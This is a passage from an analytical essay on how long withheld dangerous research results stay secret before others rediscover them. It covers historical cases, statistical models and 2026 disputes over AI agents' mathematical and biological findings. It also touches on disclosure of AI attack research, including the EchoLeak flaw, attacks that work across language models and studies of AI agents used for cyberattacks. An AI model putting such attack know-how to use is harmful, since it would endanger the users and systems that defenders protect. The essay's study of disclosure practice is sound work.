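Others reached eight of the 18 results with no known help from the holders. They reached four more (the domain-name flaw, GPT-2, o1 and the quantum circuits) after the holders had announced that the result existed. Dirty Frag became known through its own fix. Four results came out because the holders published them or shared the material, before anyone else is known to have found them. Only the carbon figure stayed secret until the people it was being kept from had stopped looking.

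Ten of the 12 rediscoveries came within about a year. The other two were of the cryptographic secrets, which governments helped keep when hardly anyone outside government was working on the subject.

### Why the count is not a rate

Two in three of these withheld results were found again, but the chance of rediscovery also depends on how long a result is withheld. Aim published EchoLeak after five months, and someone else might have found it in the sixth. A rate accounts for this by dividing the number of rediscoveries by the total time in which others could have made them. In these cases there were 12 rediscoveries in about 30 years of secrecy, or one every two and a half years. But the two cryptographic secrets account for about 22 of those years, and without them there was one rediscovery every ten months. Because leaving out two cases changes the estimate this much, it is not much use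 for predicting the next case.

The cases are not independent either. The four nuclear papers of 1940 all came from one small circle of physicists and were withheld from the same German rivals.

A more serious problem is that withheld results are more likely to become known if someone else finds them. IBM's and GCHQ's secrets became public only after academics had made the same discoveries. People whose secret has held usually have a good reason to stay silent, but rediscovery gives them a reason to speak up. Suppose scientists withheld 100 results and others found 40 of them within ten years. If historians hear of 30 of those 40, but only six of the 60 that stayed secret, 83% of the known cases end in rediscovery, about twice the true share of 40%.

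Other gaps in the record make withholding look better than it is. A researcher who holds back a paper and sees a rival publish the same thing three weeks later will probably shelve the manuscript and never mention it. Famous cases tend to involve an event such as a quarrel, a war or a government inquiry, and a three-week delay rarely leads to any of these. The record also omits many people who found a result second and kept quiet. Historians can date the German rediscoveries of 1940 and 1941 because Germany lost the war and its secret reports became available, but most rivals' files never become available.

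Nobody knows how large these opposite errors are, so nobody can correct for them. The best remedy is a complete list of secrets, compiled without regard to what later happened to them. RAND's study of one group's software exploits came close to using such a list. Outsiders had disclosed 40% of that stockpile over 14 years.

### How often scientists reach the same result

Research on ordinary science covers many more discoveries. By 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 that two or more people made independently. Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, argued that such "multiples" were normal and that "singletons", discoveries made only once, were the ones that needed explaining. He thought that for most singletons, someone else was working toward the same discovery and stopped when the first discoverer published. He also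 pointed to how much scientists care about being first, since they would hardly hurry if nobody else were likely to make the same discovery. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments.

Once a scientist has published a result, nobody can find out whether another would have reached it alone. Unpublished results make this possible to test. *Classics in Historiography of Science* repeats Merton's example of Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English scientist, who left many discoveries unpublished that others later made without knowing of his work. Most of the secrets of the 1940s and 1970s were also rediscovered independently. But Merton claimed only that others would eventually make a discovery, not that they would make it soon. Someone with a dangerous result needs to know whether that will take two months, as it did for Turner, or 16 years.

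The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton's statistical models treat discovery as less inevitable. Many people each have a small chance of making a given discovery, so the number who make it follows a Poisson distribution. If the average number is μ, the probability that exactly k people make the discovery is

e^(−μ) μ^k / k!.

If possible discoveries have one discoverer on average (μ = 1), 37% have none, 37% have exactly one, and 26% have two or more. Multiples can therefore be common even when more than a third of possible discoveries are never made. For a researcher who already has a result, the model gives a 63% chance that at least one other person will find it, or 18% if μ is 0.2.

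Different versions of the model predict the same pattern of double and triple discoveries but give different estimates of how many possible discoveries nobody makes. Lists of known discoveries can't show which estimate is right. They are also a poor guide to μ for any one idea, because μ depends on how many people are looking for that idea.

For *Competition in Science* (1974), the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed probability samples of American scientists. More than 60% had seen another scientist publish one of their discoveries first at least once, and about a third were worried about this happening to their current work. The first figure covers whole careers, so the risk for each result could be low. A scientist with 30 results to publish and a 3% chance of being beaten to each one has about a 60% chance of being beaten at least once (1 − 0.97^30). The figure also covers only the time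 between discovery and publication, so it can't show how long a result would have stayed unknown if its finder had never published. Rivals more often beat scientists who published a lot and whose work was often cited. Results withheld in busy fields are probably also found again sooner.

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, two economists, used the Protein Data Bank to study the losers of scientific races as well as the winners. Biologists deposit the protein structures they determine there, and a result stays visible even if a rival publishes first and the loser's paper never appears. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), Hill and Stein identified more than 1,600 races in the database between 1999 and 2017. Stein (2021) reports that the losing teams were only 2.5% less likely to publish but received 20% fewer citations, and that losing had modest effects on academic careers.

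Teams that are close to a result therefore usually finish it, even after someone else has published. If one team had withheld its structure, the delay would have lasted only as long as its lead. The study also suggests that researchers who pause for a few months to warn defenders risk less credit than they may fear, since those who come second still get most of the usual attention. It is less informative about researchers who never publish.

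Protein structures are easier for separate teams to find independently than many dangerous ideas. Biologists often know in advance which proteins they want to solve, and they use similar equipment, whereas almost no outsider was looking for IBM's attack on ciphers. The number of races is also not enough to estimate the chance that a particular structure has a second team working on it, because that chance depends on how many structures had only one team.

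### The Navier–Stokes proof

AI tools have already made duplicate discoveries routine in some software projects. Two disputes in September 2026 offer evidence from other fields. In both, an AI company announced a result close to researchers' unpublished work, and outsiders could not easily tell how the company had reached it. Neither result was dangerous, and the researchers were not holding their work back for fear of harm.

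The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. A famous problem with a $1 million prize was whether they can "blow up", meaning predict infinite speeds. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were working on this through the Euler equations, a simpler version that leaves out friction inside the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that on 15 August they found a blow-up of the Euler equations under a smooth outside force.

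They had not yet published when OpenAI heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of the prize problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company then set AI agents to work on all the open ones. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents proved that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up without any outside force. A group of about 10,000 then proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with a smooth force, 88 hours after the effort began. OpenAI published the proof on 8 September, the day after Buckmaster announced the Euler result.

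Buckmaster was suspicious because he knew of almost nobody else using an outside force. He and Alpöge had also been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. He asked the company whether it had trained its model on those sessions and, by his account, got no answer. He said he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone.

OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release. At first it said it could not rule out, "while unlikely", that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. A day later it said that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system "in any way, including training", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. That period includes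 the August breakthrough but not older drafts. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, called Buckmaster's allegations "false and inflammatory".

Independent rediscovery is plausible here because the approach was already public. The European Mathematical Society (2026) says that OpenAI's proof follows a strategy closely related to one that Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested, and Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work. The official problem statement also includes versions with an outside force, and OpenAI says it gave these to separate groups of agents. A leak isn't needed to explain the proof, but only OpenAI has the records that might rule one out. Buckmaster has asked for an independent investigation.

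Nobody disputes that a hint played a part. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the rumour: "We were curious if ours could do it too." The rumour was exaggerated. OpenAI believed that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes and learned only afterwards that their result was about Euler. A false report, like a true one, can evidently start a search if someone believes it and can afford to look. OpenAI put the cost of its search in the millions of dollars.

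The mathematician Terence Tao warned that if a rumour alone can trigger such an effort, researchers may stop sharing promising directions. They would then be withholding ideas to protect their credit, and it would be even harder to tell from silence whether someone had found something dangerous.

### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) describes a system found in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 agents running the company's Claude model searched DNA data for 21 hours and noticed a long series of repeats beside a known kind of enzyme. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system from which scientists developed gene editing, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

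Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known of the repeats for more than one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that the team had not published its findings but had shared some of them with Claude while writing code and manuscripts. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes Mestre as calling the two results "essentially the same finding". He did not claim that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the company implied.

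Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its molecular biology team could not see them. It had said in its announcement that its scientists gave "only high-level direction". According to Bot Mutiny's description of the technical report, the agents ran the first search without human intervention, but the authors directed the later analysis.

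Here too, others could have made the discovery without a leak. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that many people in the field already knew about these systems. But outsiders cannot compare the two findings while Mestre's remains unpublished. A dated manuscript held by a journal, as Szilard's friends proposed in 1939, could show who was first, though not how Anthropic made its finding.

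Mestre has stopped using Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026). A researcher with a dangerous result would have more reason for caution. Writing a draft with an AI company's tools sends it outside the laboratory, even if the company never trains on it.

### What AI speeds up

The time before rediscovery includes the wait until someone starts looking and the search that follows. In these two disputes the searches took 88 hours and 21 hours, but the waits were very different. OpenAI began within weeks of the pair's August result because it had heard a rumour, while Mestre's team had known of the repeats for more than a year before Anthropic's announcement.

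Suppose others take 12 months on average to start looking for a withheld result and another six months to find it. If AI reduces the search to a day, the secret lasts about 12 months instead of 18. A rumour that makes someone start at once does much more damage when the search is this fast, because the secret then lasts a day instead of six months.

AI helps less when finding a result takes physical work. Software could check every step of the Navier–Stokes proof, and OpenAI says this took 17 hours. The enzyme agents found a pattern in existing data, but human scientists still had to do the lab work, and by mid-October nobody knew what the system was for. In 1940, a modern AI system might have suggested Turner's route to plutonium very quickly, but Fermi and Anderson would still have needed their graphite to measure carbon.

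## What the successful cases had in common

In *Lessons from Suppressing Research* (2011), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin describes an attack on the Domain Name System that he found about 20 years earlier and decided not to publish. He shared his paper only with trusted colleagues and with CERT, an organisation that coordinates responses to attacks on computers. Attackers eventually used the method, and he does not know whether someone leaked it, stole it or rediscovered it. He concluded that he had been wrong to withhold the paper, because the delay had mainly hindered work on countermeasures.

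Dan Kaminsky's attack on the Domain Name System stayed secret for only 16 weeks in 2008, but software companies released fixes in that time. IBM kept an attack on ciphers secret for at least 14 years, while designers who did not know of it built ciphers that it could break. A secret may therefore last for years without protecting anyone, even though a few weeks may be enough for a fix. Some conditions mainly help a secret last and others mainly help people use the delay, though each has exceptions.

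| Condition | Mainly affects | Case that supports it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few groups can do the work | length | IBM's attack: hardly anyone else was looking | Szilard's chain reaction: Landau had the idea the same year |
| Published results do not give the answer away | length | Google's circuits: the team's earlier paper revealed a key technique | IBM's attack: the cipher it shaped was public for over a decade |
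| Nobody announces the secret | length | Kaminsky's flaw: 14 weeks in silence, 13 days after the announcement | Botulinum toxin: nobody else found the gene after the announcement |
| Everyone able to publish agrees | length | Fission neutrons, 1939: Joliot's refusal ended the plan | Dirty Frag: an outsider worked out the flaw from a public fix |
| Silent researchers get credit or pay | length | Breit's committee promised credit, and authors cooperated | Fission neutrons, 1939: the plan protected priority, but the French refused |
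| People who can build defences hear privately | usefulness | Microsoft's toxin variants: DNA companies improved their software | Bellovin's attack: CERT knew, but attackers still used it |
| A date or event ends the secrecy | usefulness | Kaminsky's flaw: companies released their fixes together | Botulinum toxin: the antitoxin that should have ended the secrecy already existed |

### What makes a secret last

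A small field gives little protection to an idea that needs no equipment. Weart writes that Szilard alone had been concentrating on the problem of nuclear energy since 1933, but Landau also thought of a chain reaction. Turner's route to plutonium, which also needed only reasoning, stayed secret from Germany for about two months. The carbon measurement, by contrast, required tons of graphite and careful work with impurities, and the German Army still lacked an accurate figure after 22 months.

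Some dangerous projects require several pieces of information. Lewis and colleagues argue that the piece hardest to discover is the most hazardous to release, because it saves an attacker the most work. That piece usually also takes others the longest to rediscover, so withholding tends to gain the most time for the most hazardous results.

Published clues are most useful to people who know what to look for. Martin Hellman's group worked out several of IBM's design rules from the public tables without recognising the attack they were meant to stop. André Schrottenloher had a clearer target, since Google had announced what its circuits could do and how few resources they needed. Gidney had expected someone to connect the announcement with his team's earlier paper. Researchers who have already published the main clue have more reason not to announce what they are withholding.

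Some announcements give away much less. Willis (2025), of Google's Project Zero, describes a trial in which the team says publicly, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product has it and when the deadline expires. The team gives no technical details. Willis expects this not to help attackers, partly because everyone already assumes that complicated software has flaws.

How much a hint helps depends on how surprising it is. Suppose the expected reward from a search is proportional to the chance that there is something to find. If attackers put that chance at 95%, an announcement that confirms it raises the expected reward by about 5%. If they put it at 10%, the reward becomes ten times as large. The Navier–Stokes rumour was closer to the second case, since few people expected anyone to solve a famous prize problem that week. Willis was probably right about ordinary flaws in 2025,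 but AI tools have since made it easier to search a single named product, so a weak hint may now be worth following.

It is hard to get a large group to agree to stay silent. Ron Fouchier, quoted by Bellovin, had a list of more than 100 organisations and probably 1,000 experts who would need the details of his bird flu virus. He thought the information would be "on the street" once more than ten people had it. To keep the chance of any leak among 1,000 people to 10%, each person's chance of leaking would have to be about 1 in 9,500. But his limit of ten was too pessimistic for people with a shared interest in silence. Microsoft's team told an industry consortium about its toxin variants five months before publishing, and no leak is publicly known.

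The evidence that credit mattered is weaker. Breit promised authors that their papers would keep their original dates, but Ernest Lawrence said he changed his mind because of the war. Herbert Anderson, a graduate student with no established reputation, had withheld his thesis weeks before Breit promised anything. Nobody seems to have tried Szilard's proposal to pay young physicists for their silence. GCHQ's salaried mathematicians kept quiet for more than 20 years, but their employer also forbade them to publish. Credit may make it fairer and easier to ask researchers to withhold their work, but it may not determine whether they agree.

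### What makes the time useful

Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who gain most from publication, and they also consider when publication helps defenders. Defenders gain most when they did not already know of the danger, an effective defence is possible, people are available to work on it, and the defence can easily be distributed to everyone at risk.

A private warning can give defenders many of these benefits without helping attackers, but it has to reach people who can act on it. Kaminsky told the companies that wrote the vulnerable software, and they agreed on a common defence. Bellovin also had a private channel, but it did not lead to a defence in time. In his account, he mentions no company that was preparing a fix and no date by which he would publish.

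A deadline gives the people who receive a warning a reason to act. Google Project Zero (2019) publishes its report on a flaw after 90 days or 30 days after users can get a fix, whichever comes first. Bellovin writes that companies too often deny the problem or threaten the finder when they receive a private report, and fix the flaw only when publication forces them to.

A fix may also exist before it reaches users. After a chip maker repairs its software, for example, the company that sells the finished device still has to add the repair and send it out. Willis calls this delay the "upstream patch gap" and wants early announcements to alert device companies. An embargo that ends when the first company has a fix may therefore end too soon.

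If secrecy is meant to end when a particular event happens, outsiders need a way to check whether it has happened. Nobody could check this for the botulinum gene without the strain. A set end date would have ended the secrecy even though Stephen Arnon's team was mistaken.

Withholding the carbon measurement shows that a delay can be useful even without a defence against the danger. Breit's committee offered no way to protect a city from an atomic bomb, but the delay helped because the United States was in a race with Germany, which gave up on graphite before it had the figure. This benefit depended on the war, so the case would be a poor model for a secret whose holders have no rival.

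Researchers who study AI attacks do not always help defenders use the time. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents for cyberattacks and found one that reported coordinated disclosure. Many of the others may have had no specific flaw to report. But only 31% mentioned countermeasures, and most of that advice was brief and generic.

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that the field rewards research on attacks too much relative to research on defences. It acknowledges that attack research may deserve more attention where the main threats are poorly understood. The case for rewarding defence is stronger for known weaknesses, because withholding details of an attack achieves little if nobody is working on a remedy.

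### Why AI may differ from computer security

Much of the early debate about publishing AI research borrowed from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", also called coordinated disclosure. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students who released a copy, told Shevlane and Dafoe that software flaws often stay private for only about a month, and criticised OpenAI for waiting several months.

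Shevlane and Dafoe think this comparison can mislead, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits that nobody can patch. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People commonly recognise one another by voice, and it would be a burden for everyone to stop trusting what they hear.

Detection is only a partial answer. The paper introducing the text generator Grover found that after a detector filtered out the articles it could catch, the rest were harder to detect, though training the detector on many of them helped. A system that looked for fake voices might have to monitor private calls, and would sometimes flag real people. Defenders may also learn little from publication if they are large technology companies that could have found the result themselves.

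Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They do not weigh the other benefits of open science, so their conclusion is only part of a case for withholding.

Their distinction works better for some AI problems than for others. Private disclosure suited EchoLeak because it resembled an ordinary software flaw, which Microsoft could repair on its own servers. No company had a similar remedy for attacks that work on many language models.

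AI also changes who can use a published method. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that setting up a biological laboratory is expensive, while using an off-the-shelf language model costs very little. A modest improvement that makes attacks cheaper can therefore be dangerous even without a new scientific idea. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats AI's effect on the balance between attack and defence as an open question, but cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology.

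### Mistakes about danger

One objection to withholding is that researchers are poor judges of danger, sometimes underestimating it and sometimes overestimating it. Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published their work on neptunium because they did not connect it with fission, and Arnon's team withheld the gene sequence of a toxin that doctors could already treat.

A danger can also be easy to miss in a single paper. Some critics thought GPT-2 was of little use for propaganda because people could not easily control what it wrote, but later models began to remove that limit. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore advise researchers to judge the methods likely to follow from a paper as well as the paper itself.

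Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a danger can do far more harm than overestimating it. Suppose a result would probably do 1 unit of harm but has a 5% chance of doing 100. The expected harm is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100, or about 6 units, six times the most likely harm. But someone with enough imagination can find a small chance of catastrophe in almost any result.

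Comparing worst cases limits this reasoning somewhat. Lewis and colleagues think botulinum toxin is more likely to be used for terrorism than to cause a global catastrophe, since even governments have struggled to spread such toxins widely. They think the benefits of faster testing may have justified at least limited disclosure. They would require stronger reasons for publishing the mousepox experiment, because it could have helped someone make vaccine-resistant smallpox.

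Bird flu was a harder case because the virus might also become more contagious naturally. Withholding the mutations made deliberate misuse more difficult, but also made it harder to watch for the same changes in nature. The right level of caution depended on which danger was greater. The advisory board first recommended leaving the mutations out, but later split over whether to publish Fouchier's revised paper.

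Secrecy can also hide mistakes. Trail of Bits could find the bugs in Google's proof because the program that checked the circuits was public. The Linux kernel project tells people to report most flaws openly, since a small closed group is less likely to find the best fix. Both examples are reasons to publish as much of the surrounding work as possible, even when one part is too dangerous to release.

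*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), which tested AI systems on real software flaws, follows this approach. The researchers reported the flaws privately and published anonymised results, but withheld the targets, the attack instructions and the patches. They acknowledge that this makes it harder for others to repeat the tests. That loss is easier to accept while disclosure is pending than it would be if the restrictions were permanent.

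Outsiders may also put a secret to better use than its holders. James Ellis, who first worked out public-key encryption at GCHQ, once told Whitfield Diffie, "You did more with it than we did." Bellovin notes that open cryptography helped stop the copying of mobile phone identities. Criminals did this in the 1990s, largely so that drug dealers could make anonymous calls, until phone networks adopted cryptographic checks. The NSA may have lost intelligence when the field opened up, but the country became more secure.

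### "Someone else will find it"

In the autumn of 1945, William Stephens and eight young colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania set out to learn how the atomic bomb worked and publish the details. The War Department disagreed with them about secrecy, but former Manhattan Project scientists also argued that there was "no secret to be kept", according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. They were right that another country could build the bomb, though the Soviet Union did not test one until 1949, even with help from spies.

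Researchers can excuse almost anything by arguing that someone else would eventually reach the same result. C. P. Snow used this argument in 1939 to deny that making an atomic bomb raised an ethical problem. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publishing a result does less harm if attackers would find it themselves anyway, but they tell researchers to disregard what other researchers might publish.

The constant-rate model gives another reply. If n other groups each find the result at a rate of r a year, withholding gains an average of 1/(nr) years. Let h be the harm that publication would do each year, b the good it would do each year, and c any fixed cost of withholding, such as lost credit. The value of withholding is then

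(h − b)/(nr) − c.

Early rediscovery reduces the harm that withholding prevents and the good that the world loses by the same proportion. It is therefore a reason to publish a result that does more harm than good only if the delay is so short that the fixed burden of withholding outweighs the net harm prevented.

Suppose h is 10, b is 4 and c is 1, in the same units. With one other group working at a rate of 0.25 a year, the secret lasts four years on average and withholding is worth 23. With ten such groups, it lasts less than five months on average, but withholding is still worth 1.4. Withholding stops being worthwhile if the secret lasts less than two months on average. When Carlini's team withheld the size of one part of GPT-3.5, another team published an estimate three days later, so even a small c would have outweighed the benefit.

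The delay also depends on what the other groups would do with the result. If three of four groups would also withhold it, only the fourth could end the secrecy, and the average delay would rise from one year to four. Shared restraint can therefore be valuable even if not every group takes part, though a single group that refuses still limits the delay.

Time is worth more when defenders can use it. Suppose a defence takes T months to build and distribute, and the secret lasts m months on average. If defenders start at once, attackers have the result before the defence is ready for an average of

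T − m(1 − e^(−T/m)) months.

This assumes that anyone who finds the result makes it available to attackers immediately, so it probably underestimates the benefit of withholding.

| Time needed for a defence | Exposure if published at once | Exposure if the secret lasts 12 months on average | Exposure if it lasts 1 month on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 0.04 months | 0.4 months |
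| 3 months | 3 months | 0.3 months | 2.0 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 4.4 months | 11 months |
| 60 months | 60 months | 48 months | 59 months |

If a secret lasts a month on average and the repair takes a month, warning the defenders privately cuts users' average exposure from about 30 days to 11. If nobody warns the defenders, they start the repair only when the secret gets out, and users are exposed for as long as they would have been after immediate publication. For a defence that takes five years, such as replacing cryptography throughout an industry, a secret that lasts a year on average still leaves users exposed for about four years, even with a private warning.
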